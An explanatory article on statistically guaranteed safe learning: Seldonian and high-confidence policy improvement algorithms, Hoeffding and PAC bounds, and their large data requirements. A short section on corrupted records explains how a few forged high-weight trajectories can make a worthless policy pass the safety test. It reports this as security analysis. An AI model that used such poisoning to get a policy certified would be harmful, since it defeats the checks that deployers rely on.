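# Why statistically guaranteed safe learning methods rarely reach industrial practice

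## What a statistical safety guarantee promises

A machine learning system's behaviour depends on the sample of data it learns from. Training on last month's records instead of this month's would produce a slightly different system, possibly a worse one. Statistically guaranteed safe learning tries to limit this risk. Its methods come with a statistical guarantee, which is a proof that, under stated assumptions about the data, the method's output breaks a stated requirement with at most some small probability. For example, a clinic might require that a new insulin-dosing rule cause no more episodes of low blood sugar than the present rule. The method would either return a new rule, with a known limit on the risk that the rule fails this requirement, or return nothing.

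Much of the work dates from 2015. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts, Thomas (2015) hoped that such algorithms would lead to reinforcement learning being widely adopted for suitable real-world problems. How far industry has adopted the algorithms is hard to establish, partly because companies publish only some of what they run and partly because "adopting" a method can mean several things.

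### Policies, returns and delta

Reinforcement learning is the study of systems that learn to make sequences of decisions from rewards. A policy is the rule that sets how likely each action is in each situation. For a language model, it sets how likely each response is to a prompt. A trajectory is the record of one run of a policy, with its situations, actions and rewards in order. The return is the trajectory's total reward, often with later rewards counting for less, and Thomas rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. The user cares about the expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce, but can only estimate it from a finite number of runs.

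Thomas's motivating case is a disease that doctors already treat by some policy, where records of past patients suggest a better one. He calls a learning method safe if it guarantees, with high confidence, that every change it makes to the policy is an improvement. This sense of "safe" is narrow because it only compares the new policy with a baseline on a measure the user specified, and a careless measure can still reward bad behaviour. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) say in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that their framework does not help with undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

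Delta (δ) is the failure probability that the user allows, so a delta of 0.05 means 95% confidence. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues stress in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019) that the data set is the only random thing in the statement. Delta is therefore not the share of patients who are harmed or the rate at which a policy misbehaves. Suppose a thousand clinics each collect their own records from the same population and run the algorithm with delta at 0.05. On average, at most 50 of them will get a rule that breaks the requirement. If the algorithm returned no rule to 900 of the clinics, those 50 could in principle make up half of the rules in use. Any one clinic's rule either meets the requirement or fails it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) therefore describes calling a policy safe as "a statement about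 our belief concerning that policy" and not about the policy itself.

Most of these proofs also assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is drawn separately from the same unchanging source. Some variants allow records from several earlier policies, but they still require the environment to stay the same. Thomas gives two examples of environments that change. A robot wears down, so last year's data no longer describe it accurately, or a bacterium becomes resistant, so the records overstate how well a drug now works. Such a difference between the data behind a guarantee and the data met in use is called distribution shift, and no choice of delta protects against it.

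### A worked example

A concentration inequality is a formula that limits how far a sample average can lie from the true average, with a stated probability. The best known is Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963. For n independent outcomes that all lie between 0 and b, the true average is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the sample average minus this margin:

margin = b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

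Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the margin in a few lines. The proof multiplies the gap between the true and the sample average by n and by some positive number t, then exponentiates the result, which magnifies large gaps. Markov's inequality implies that a positive quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its mean, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the mean here. Together they limit the probability of a gap larger than s to exp(nt²b²/8 − nts). This bound holds for every positive t and is smallest at t = 4s/b², where it equals exp(−2ns²/b²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for s gives the margin.

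For 1,000 outcomes between 0 and 1 and a delta of 0.05, the margin is the square root of ln(1/0.05)/2,000, or about 0.039. If the outcomes average 0.80, the user can state with 95% confidence that the true average is at least 0.761. Halving the margin takes four times the data, or 4,000 outcomes, because n is under a square root. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% with the same 1,000 outcomes widens the margin only from 0.039 to 0.059. The margin also grows in direct proportion to the range b, so at 95% confidence, 1,000 outcomes between 0 and 10 would give a margin of 0.39.

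The inequality requires no knowledge of the distribution beyond its range, but the policy or model under test must be fixed before anyone looks at the data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh illustrate why with two candidate policies tested on the same records. Each test may wrongly pass a bad policy with probability δ, so a procedure that returns any policy that passes can err with probability up to 2δ. The standard correction for M candidates is to replace 1/δ in the formula with M/δ. In the example, this raises the margin from 0.039 to 0.070 for 1,000 candidates and to 0.092 for a million. The alternative is to reserve some of the data for a single test of one candidate.

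### Three families of method

High-confidence reinforcement learning bounds a policy's average return. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) computes a lower confidence bound on the expected return of an untried policy, using only trajectories recorded under other policies. This kind of estimation, called off-policy evaluation, is useful when trying out a bad policy would be costly or dangerous. The same researchers then built an algorithm that searches for a better policy and outputs it only if the bound exceeds a level chosen by the user. Seldonian algorithms extend the idea to other user-defined limits.

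Certificates in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) tradition bound a model's error rate. Leslie Valiant introduced the idea in 1984. Alquier explains that the name means that, with large probability, the learned model's error is approximately equal to the correct value, which was zero in Valiant's setting. A PAC bound adds a margin to the error rate on the training data, and the margin must hold for every model the learner could have chosen. The margin therefore depends on the number of those models, which is M in the worked example, as well as on delta and the amount of data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a larger set of candidate models gives a looser bound. A neural network has no finite M, so the PAC-Bayes variant uses probability distributions over models and replaces the logarithm of M with a measure of how far the learned distribution is from one fixed before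 the data were seen. For large networks the resulting bound can be vacuous, such as an error rate of at most 140%, which is true of any model.

In the usual formulation of constrained learning, set out in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the learner maximises expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs below fixed limits. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a plant controller that incurs a cost whenever the temperature exceeds a maximum, and notes that the limit does not rule out individual violations. If the limit is an average of two minutes of overheating per run, ninety-nine runs with none and one run with 200 minutes satisfy it exactly. The main algorithms of this family enforce the limit in different ways, but, as *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for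 Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) notes, "All of them constrain an expectation." This formulation has no delta. Getting one requires estimating the cost from data and putting a confidence bound on the estimate.

### Proofs about programs, and test scores

A statistical guarantee is weaker than a formal proof that a system never enters a forbidden state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes how such proofs work in control problems. Before the system acts, a checker computes a set that contains every state the action could lead to, and allows the action only if the whole set is safe and a safe action remains available afterwards. The checker needs a model of the machine and its surroundings that covers every safety-relevant possibility. Krasowski and colleagues state that the approach does not apply where no such model exists, and nobody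 has one for a shopper, a patient or a person typing to a chatbot. Statistical methods do not need such a model, but they have to accept a delta above zero.

Formal verification and statistical guarantees can be combined. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) uses a verifier's proof that a neural network makes no errors in one region of inputs to shrink the statistical margin for the whole network.

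A score of 92.8% correct on 1,000 test examples is only an estimate of a model's accuracy, but turning it into a statistical guarantee takes little calculation. If the examples are i.i.d. and played no part in building or choosing the model, then by Hoeffding's inequality the true error rate is at most 12%, with 99% confidence. Meeting these conditions is harder than applying the formula. If a team consults the same test set fifty times while choosing among models, the test set is no longer independent of the chosen model, so the guarantee no longer applies.

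### What counts as adoption

A company can use this research in three different ways, so the answer to whether industry uses it depends on which use we mean.

It can run the full method and meet the conditions of the proof, which are data of the required kind, an exact bound, a candidate chosen without the test data, and a willingness to accept "nothing found" as an answer.

It can also run the algorithm without those conditions, as researchers themselves do. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh call an algorithm "semi-safe" if it would be safe if some reasonable but false assumption were true, such as that a sample mean follows a bell curve exactly. The 2019 paper by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues uses "quasi-Seldonian" for much the same thing. Constrained Policy Optimization, a leading algorithm of the constrained family, is backed by a theorem, but according to *Fault Identification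 Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024), the version people run replaces both the objective and the cost limit with straight-line approximations around the current policy.

A company can also adopt only one idea from these methods, such as a safety test on held-out data, a limit on how much one update can change the policy, or a penalty that grows for as long as a constraint is violated.

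There is no sharp line between the full method and the unconditioned one. Thomas and colleagues' *High Confidence Policy Improvement* acknowledges that its guarantees become approximate whenever the real problem departs from the mathematical model, and notes that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day because the audience keeps changing. For them, wrongly assuming a normal distribution may be a smaller error than assuming that the audience stays the same. Under a strict enough definition, hardly anyone uses the full method, so it is more useful to ask which conditions a deployment dropped and whether anyone checked the effect.

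### Chronology, 2015 to 2026

- 2015: Thomas and colleagues publish high-confidence off-policy evaluation in February. The policy improvement algorithm and Thomas's dissertation follow within the year.
- 2017: In March Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, revive PAC-Bayes bounds for deep learning. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) appears in May, and the first version of the Seldonian framework in August.
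- 2019: *Science* prints the Seldonian framework on 22 November. In the same year, as *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) recounts, Nagarajan and Kolter challenge the ability of one classical type of PAC bound to explain why deep networks work on new data.
- 2022: Surveys take stock of the field. Gu and colleagues judge that most applications of reinforcement learning are still simulations that leave safety out of account.
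- 2025: In June *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) brings the Seldonian safety test to the fine-tuning of language models.
- 2026: *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), in March, offers a different type of guarantee for learned policies. In November Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, still treats tight PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as something to work towards.

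## High-confidence policy improvement and Seldonian algorithms

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published a policy improvement algorithm for organisations that already run a policy, have recorded its results, and want a better policy without risking a worse one. The method had a link to industry from the start, because Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh worked at Adobe, which sells software for managing online advertising. The organisation supplies its recorded trajectories, a delta and a minimum expected return. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set delta to 0.05 and the minimum to an estimate of the current policy's performance, so a new policy had to at least match that estimate with 95% confidence.

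### One candidate, one test

The algorithm first splits the trajectories, keeping one fifth for a search and four fifths for a test.

The search compares untried policies by reweighting the records collected under the old policy. A trajectory's importance weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If a trajectory has three steps, and at each step the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action, the weight is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Multiplying each trajectory's return by its weight and averaging the results gives an estimate of the new policy's expected return. The estimate is correct on average, provided the old policy sometimes took every action the new one would take, but it can vary widely from one data set to the next.

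For each policy it considers, the search also predicts the lower confidence bound that the later test would produce, given the number of trajectories in the test set. Among the policies that look likely to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. If none looks likely to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

The safety test then computes the actual lower bound for this one candidate from the held-out four fifths of the data. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found, and the organisation keeps its current policy.

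Without the split, repeated testing would quickly raise the chance of passing a bad policy. If 100 policies all fell short of the minimum and each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one passing would be 99.4%. The policy that looks best on a data set is also often one whose performance has been overestimated. *Conformal Policy Control* calls this bias the "optimizer's curse" and notes that it persists even when the individual estimates are unbiased. A single test on held-out data avoids both problems.

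Because the guarantee comes from the test alone, any learning method could supply the candidate policy, and a poor search leads only to more answers of No Solution Found. This happens easily with small data sets, where the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on its fifth of the data and then fails the test. To reduce such failures, the researchers searched only among mixtures of the present policy and a new one. They chose the proportions by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on part of the search data and checking the result on the rest. If the present policy takes some action 40% of the time and the mixture is half and half, the candidate must take it between 20% and 70% of the time.

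### Strict and approximate bounds

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of computing the lower bound. The strict one is a concentration inequality adapted to importance weights. Hoeffding's margin grows with the range of the outcomes, which would be ruinous here, because ten steps with a ratio of 2 already give a weight of 1,024. The strict bound therefore caps every weighted return at some value c. Weighted returns are never negative, so capping can only lower their average, and a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. For n trajectories whose capped returns have sample variance s², the bound is:

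capped average − √( 2 ln(2/δ) s² / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

The algorithm uses a twentieth of the test data to choose the cap c, which must be at least 1. Lowering the cap discards more of the estimate, while raising it increases the last term.

The second method is Student's t-test, which treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed. The third is a bootstrap, which draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement and computes the bound from the spread of their averages, correcting for skew. Both methods rely on approximations that can fail in a finite sample, so the algorithm is only "semi-safe" when it uses either one. The researchers defended the bootstrap by noting that medical studies commonly use it.

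They first tried the three bounds on artificial data with a long upper tail, like that of importance-weighted returns, and allowed an error rate of 5%. The strict bound made no errors in 100,000 trials at any sample size from 20 to 2,000. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% on large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. By this measure the strict bound was wasteful, because it was less precise than it could have been with the error rate the user had accepted.

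The strict version needed a lot of data on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill. In 100 trials with 50 trajectories each, it never changed the policy. This is probably because, with 40 trajectories in the test set, the last term of the formula alone subtracts at least 0.22 from an estimate of a quantity between 0 and 1. With 900 trajectories, 720 of them in the test set, that term can be as small as 0.012, and the strict version did find improvements. Cross-validation reduced the number of trajectories needed to 400. The t-test version needed less data than the strict one, and the bootstrap version needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three jumped to an optimal policy.

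### Reusing the test data

An organisation that keeps collecting data will want to run the algorithm more than once. The paper's incremental version, Daedalus, runs the best policy accepted so far, adds the new trajectories to the search and test sets, and runs the algorithm again. Whenever it accepts a policy, it discards the old test data.

Thomas and colleagues preferred a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps the old test data. This breaks part of the proof, because the result of the first test affects which policy runs next, and therefore the new data and the next candidate. Daedalus2 then tests that candidate partly on the records that influenced it. With the strict bound, the guarantee holds only until the first change of policy. The researchers judged that the resulting bias would be small, and that a test set that grows each round was worth more than an exact proof.

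Their published error rates come from Daedalus2. On Mountain Car, it wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time with each of the three bounds, where 5% was allowed. It made no errors on a small grid puzzle or on an advertising problem built from a Fortune 20 company's data, although the performance curves for the advertising problem average only ten trials. These results support the researchers' judgement about the bias. However, the researchers dropped one of the method's conditions in the same paper that introduced it, because they wanted to get more out of their data.

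Even the full proof limits the chance of a bad solution to delta only for each separate run. In the supplement to their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues note that after k runs the chance of having returned at least one bad solution can be as high as k times delta. At a delta of 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after twenty runs. A company that retrains every day would reach that point in under three weeks unless it chose a much smaller delta, which would require more data.

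### The Seldonian framework

The 2015 algorithm guards against one kind of failure, a drop in expected return. The framework that Thomas and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019 lets the user choose what to guard against. An algorithm a receives data D and returns a solution a(D), which might be a policy or a prediction rule. The user supplies a function g that measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. The algorithm is Seldonian if:

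Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The user can set several such limits, each with its own delta. Seldonian algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who works with probabilities, whereas Asimov's laws of robotics require certainty.

The researchers' main argument for the framework is that it moves the difficult work from the user to the algorithm's designer. In ordinary machine learning, a user who wants to discourage some behaviour adds a penalty for it to the objective and must find the right weight. If the weight is too low, the behaviour persists, and if it is too high, the system performs worse than it needs to. A user of a Seldonian algorithm states the limit directly, and the designer must ensure that it holds for any g of the permitted kind. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* website, which explains the work for a general audience, argues that people who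 apply machine learning are often not experts in it, so designers should ask how a better algorithm would have prevented a failure instead of what the user did wrong.

The user must still decide what counts as undesirable and supply data that meet the assumptions. The supplement to the *Science* paper also concedes that users of a quasi-Seldonian algorithm, one that relies on an approximation such as the t-test, might not know which false assumptions it makes. They have to trust the designer about assumptions they cannot easily check.

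The Seldonian framework counts No Solution Found as acceptable behaviour, so an algorithm that always returns it satisfies every constraint. The guarantee alone therefore doesn't show that an algorithm is useful, and one also has to know how often it returns a solution. Returning No Solution Found is harmless where an existing policy can stay in place, but Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may not suit problems that require some other decision. No Solution Found also gives the algorithm a way to respond to impossible requests, such as a request to satisfy two definitions of fairness that no prediction rule can satisfy together.

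The supplement measures how often strict and approximate algorithms return a rule, using invented data on job applicants. The task was to predict aptitude while keeping the average errors for two groups within 0.1 of each other, with 95% confidence. The strict algorithm, built on Hoeffding's inequality, needed about 300,000 applicants to return a rule more than half the time. The approximate algorithm, which uses a t-test, needed about 10,000 and still erred less than 5% of the time. Few employers have records on 300,000 applicants. The researchers describe the approximate algorithms as a "nice middle-ground" between impractical guarantees and weak ones.

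### Predicting students' grades

The first of the two main demonstrations in *Science* used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict their average grades over three semesters from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods (linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest) overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The average errors for the two groups differed by 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. Thomas and colleagues set a limit of 0.05 on this gap, with 95% confidence. Their quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept it to 0.03 or less, but made slightly larger prediction errors overall.

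An ordinary penalty could get close to this with a weight of 1.0, which left a gap of 0.04, but a weight of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26. The researchers say that even the better weight would exceed the limit more than 5% of the time. The benefit of the Seldonian version was that nobody had to find the right weight, and a bad choice could not go unnoticed.

This experiment is a weaker test of the 95% guarantee than one might expect from the number of students. The researchers trained each method on all the students but one, predicted that student's grade, and repeated this for every student. Any two training sets are almost identical, so the whole experiment is close to a single trial.

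A second, more informative experiment on the same records tested predictions of whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness, with 250 random samples at each training set size. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the fairness limits less than 5% of the time throughout. Two existing methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke at least one limit. The comparison is partly uneven because neither method was built for all five definitions, but both also failed on small samples under definitions they were built for. The tradeoff for the Seldonian algorithms' reliability was that on small samples they often returned nothing and were sometimes less accurate.

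### Simulated insulin doses

The second demonstration concerned type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a patient can calculate an insulin dose from two personal settings:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR

If blood sugar is 50 units above the target and a meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CF of 12.5 and a CR of 10 give a dose of 50/12.5 + 60/10 = 10 units of insulin. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 11. The right settings differ between people, and too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues assumed that a doctor had proposed a range for each setting and that the patient had used different values from those ranges each day. The algorithm had to find a better, narrower range without making low blood sugar more common, again with 95% confidence.

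The patient was simulated, in software that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. In 200 trials, a standard algorithm always proposed a change and often made low blood sugar more prevalent, while the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made it more prevalent. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return new settings with about one month of data and always did so with five months. Zero errors in 200 trials is strong evidence that its error rate on this patient was below the permitted 5%, since a true rate above 1.5% would probably have produced at least one error. The error rate also stayed well below 5% in shorter experiments on ten simulated adults, with 32 trials each.

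The algorithm in this demonstration chose among only 27 ranges fixed in advance, so instead of splitting the data it could test all of them on the same data and divide delta by 28 to compensate. It also used the t-test, an approximate method that the researchers said they chose because strict ones often need large amounts of data. The much-cited result of one to five months therefore comes from an algorithm with an approximate guarantee and a short list of options.

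The experiment also shows that such an algorithm enforces only the constraints it is given. The new settings slightly increased the time that the patient spent with high blood sugar, which no constraint limited. When the researchers reran the experiment with a limit on high blood sugar instead, each of the 27 ranges either broke the limit or gave a lower expected return, and the algorithm returned No Solution Found every time.

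Thomas and colleagues call all these applications "proof of principle" and say that neither insulin algorithm is meant for direct use in clinical practice. A clinical version would need, among other things, a better dosing formula and simulations that include exercise.

### Extensions, 2019 to 2026

Stanford News, whose university took part in the work, presented the *Science* paper as a way for designers to build in safeguards against specific outcomes such as gender bias. It reported that the group was not ready to test the insulin algorithm on people. On the UMass Amherst site, the researchers call their algorithms "surprisingly simple" and hope readers will think they can improve on them.

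Much of the later academic work relaxes one assumption or another. *Conformal Policy Control* mentions a method by Chandak and colleagues (2020) that forecasts how an environment will change, and one by Giguere and colleagues (2022) whose fairness guarantee still holds when the make-up of the population changes. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) gives guarantees for environments not seen in training, as long as they come from the same distribution as the training environments. These methods address part of the objection that conditions change over time. Each still needs some assumption about how the new conditions relate to the old, because past data would otherwise give no information about them.

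Researchers outside the original group have also taken up the idea. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, consider a warehouse robot that must work alongside robots it does not control. They say the 2019 algorithm cannot scale to large problems of this kind because importance sampling is too inefficient. Their version reduces the variance by adding a model of the environment and of the other robots' behaviour, learned from a separate part of the data. They tested it on three simulated problems, including an extended form of blackjack. Also in 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applied the split, the single candidate and the safety test to language models.

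By 2026 some researchers were looking for a different kind of guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control*, several of whose authors worked at the biotechnology company Genentech, objects that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a model that someone else has trained. The safety test could be run on such a model, since the proof does not depend on where a candidate comes from, but it could only accept or reject the model. The newer method keeps a rejected model partly usable by filtering its actions so that it stays close enough to a policy known to be safe. However, it limits only the expected harm and does not guarantee that a particular deployed policy is within the limit with probability 1 − δ. A company that has already paid to train a model may well prefer this trade-off.

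### Corrupted records

All these proofs assume that the data are genuine. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) analysed the worst-case effect of an attacker altering the training data. They found that a couple of Seldonian reinforcement learning methods were "extremely sensitive to even a few data corruptions."

Importance weights can make this possible. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 test records are forgeries, each with a return of 1 and an importance weight of 100, and that the other 990 contribute nothing. The average weighted return is then 1, and the t-test puts the true expected return at 0.48 or more with 95% confidence. A worthless policy would pass any test that set the minimum return below 0.48. The forger only needs to insert trajectories that the new policy would be much more likely to produce than the old one, without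 altering the algorithm or knowing how the search works.

Faulty sensors and logging errors can corrupt records without any attacker, although random faults are less likely to do the worst possible damage. In *Security Analysis* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas also proposed a more robust algorithm and demonstrated it on a grid world and a diabetes simulation. NeurIPS accepted the paper, but the meta-review suggested warning casual readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace a field's own safety requirements. A diabetes treatment, for example, would still need medical oversight.

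### The toolkit and the record of use

Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* now lets people try Seldonian algorithms without writing their own. One of its Python libraries runs the algorithms, and another measures how much data they need and how they compare with other methods. A graphical interface lets beginners write constraints. The toolkit only handles models with a fixed set of adjustable parameters, which excludes random forests and support vector machines, two common kinds of model.

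The toolkit's own diabetes tutorial shows how much judgement a user still needs. Seldonian ML's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* simulated 2,500 days for one virtual patient and at first let the algorithm choose a range of settings of any size. The algorithm shrank the range until only a few of the recorded days fell inside it, so a handful of good days could make a policy look excellent. Penalising small ranges did not fully solve this, so the tutorial fixed the size of the range by hand. The safety test is meant to catch bad candidates but does not help the search find good ones, which required people who understood both the method and the problem. The tutorial, like the *Science* paper, calls itself a proof of concept.

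Evidence of use outside research is thin. The Seldonian ML home page lists nine areas of academic work that build on the framework but names no company, hospital or public agency that runs a Seldonian algorithm. This is only weak evidence that none does, because the software is free to download and a business has little reason to tell the developers how it uses it. Adobe was the most likely early user, since it employed two of the inventors of the 2015 algorithm and helped fund the *Science* paper with a gift. However, the advertising results in the 2015 paper come from simulated visitors, and the paper does not report that Adobe or anyone else used the algorithm to control live advertisements.

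## How much data a strict bound needs, and how cautious it makes the learner

Strict bounds need far more data than approximate ones, as the Mountain Car and job-applicant experiments showed. In reinforcement learning, this is mainly because importance weights can be large enough to make standard concentration inequalities vacuous.

### Why the weights get so large

The new policy's expected return is the sum, over all possible trajectories τ, of each trajectory's return R(τ) times its probability under the new policy. The records come from the old policy. Multiplying and dividing each term by the trajectory's probability under the old policy leaves the sum unchanged:

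Σ P_new(τ) R(τ) = Σ P_old(τ) × [ P_new(τ) / P_old(τ) ] × R(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories that the old policy produces, so we can estimate it from recorded trajectories. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight.

Computing the weight requires no knowledge of the environment. A trajectory's probability is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. The responses are equally likely under both policies, so they cancel, leaving one ratio per step:

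weight = (new ÷ old probability of action 1) × (new ÷ old probability of action 2) × …

The average weight is 1, but the largest possible weight grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the ratio at each step can reach 2.88, the weight of a 20-step trajectory can reach 2.88²⁰, or about 1.5 billion. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues generated 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps on a simplified Mountain Car. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, although the theoretical maximum was above a billion.

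### Four bounds on the same data

The researchers then computed a 95% lower bound on the new policy's expected return in four ways:

| Inequality | What the margin depends on | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | sample variance, and largest possible value divided by n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | the whole sample, including the largest observed value | 0.055 |
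| Thomas and colleagues' new bound | sample variance after capping, and the cap | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are negative, so they add nothing to the fact that the return cannot be negative. With 100,000 trajectories, Hoeffding's margin is 0.00387 times the range, so a range of 1.5 billion gives a margin of 5.8 million. (The paper's text puts the range at about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, but the first two table entries both imply 1.5 billion.) Shrinking Hoeffding's margin to 0.037, the gap between the sample average and the new bound, would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ trajectories.

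Most of this caution is unnecessary for a lower bound. The danger is that the sample average is too high, and a huge weight that never appeared in the sample cannot have raised it. Anderson's inequality therefore does not depend on the largest possible value. With this much data, its effect is to replace the 430 highest observations with zeros. However, it requires all the trajectories to come from a single old policy, and it tends to be loose when there is no long tail.

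The new bound caps every weighted return at a value c, as in the same researchers' policy improvement algorithm, so c replaces the largest possible value in the formula. With the best cap on Mountain Car, around 100, the term that had subtracted 129,703 subtracts about 0.009. The bound is still a fifth below the sample average, partly because the capped values vary and partly because the cap removes the part of any weighted return above c.

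### The price of certifying an advertising policy

Thomas and colleagues also tested the bound on a marketing problem. They trained a simulator of visitors' behaviour on records from a Fortune 50 company's website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. At each of 20 steps, a policy chose between two classes of advertisement and earned a reward of 1 if the visitor clicked. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one 0.086, which is 12% more. They measured both averages by running each policy a million times in the simulator.

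With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's performance was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement. With 5 million it was 0.0803, which certifies a gain of 5%. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22.

A busy website could collect 2 million trajectories in a week if 300,000 people visited each day and each supplied one. It would take longer in practice, because a trajectory covers 20 advertising decisions, but the old policy earns money in the meantime. Most hospitals and robots can't collect that many. One widely used set of intensive-care records contains 19,275 patients with sepsis, about a hundredth of that number. A robot whose runs last five minutes would have to work continuously for 19 years to produce 2 million trajectories.

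Much of the data requirement comes from evaluating the new policy without running it. By a rough calculation that treats clicks as independent and uses a normal approximation, 10,000 trajectories recorded under the new policy would usually be enough to show that it beats 0.0765. A company that can safely show the new policy to a small share of its visitors in an online A/B test can therefore compare it with the old one using much less data. Strict off-policy bounds are most valuable where such a trial is dangerous, but those settings often have the least data.

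### Longer sequences

The data needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Suppose there are two actions, the old policy picks each half of the time, and the new policy picks them 80% and 20% of the time. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.6 and 0.4, so the average squared ratio under the old policy is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight after H steps is 1.36^H. Roughly that many recorded trajectories carry as much information as one trajectory from the new policy. That means about 22 recorded trajectories for 10 steps, 469 for 20 and 220,000 for 40.

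*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) reports that Guo, Thomas and Brunskill showed more generally in 2017 that the data required by improvement methods based on importance sampling grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Thomas's own earlier approach has this limit.

The exponential growth comes from weighting whole trajectories. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) instead weights each step by how much more often the new policy would reach the situation at that step. The method's worst-case squared error grows only with the cube of the number of steps. In the paper's experiments with 1,024 trajectories, ordinary importance sampling worked better on short sequences but deteriorated quickly on longer ones. The newer method needs each situation's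 description to include everything relevant to what happens next, which is a strong requirement when describing a patient or a shopper.

Short sequences do not guarantee a useful bound either. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) tested bounds on eight data sets of single decisions, with 1,484 to 28,056 examples. For learned policies, the margin for sampling error ranged from 0.26 to more than 3, depending on the method and the data set. A success rate lies between 0 and 1, so a margin above 1 makes the bound useless. Weights also become large when the new policy often does what the old one rarely did. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drug treatment after a stroke using records of 44,894 Korean patients, with only two decisions per patient. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample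 size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total.

### Sepsis and the effective sample size

This equivalent number of useful records is the effective sample size. The usual formula squares the sum of the weights, then divides by the sum of the squared weights. The result equals the number of records when all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 when one record has nearly all the weight.

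In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a system that learned from intensive-care records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used importance sampling to estimate that its policy would save lives. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), to which Komorowski also contributed, examined how trustworthy such estimates are.

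The researchers used the 19,275 sepsis patients mentioned above. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The only reward came at the end and depended on whether the patient survived. The researchers learned a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855. Because the policy recommended exactly one treatment at each step, a patient's record had a weight of zero unless the doctors had given that treatment every time.

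On average, only 25 of the 3,855 records had a weight above zero. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 records. If the 25 patients had been a random sample, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence would have been 24 percentage points, more than the death rate of 21%.

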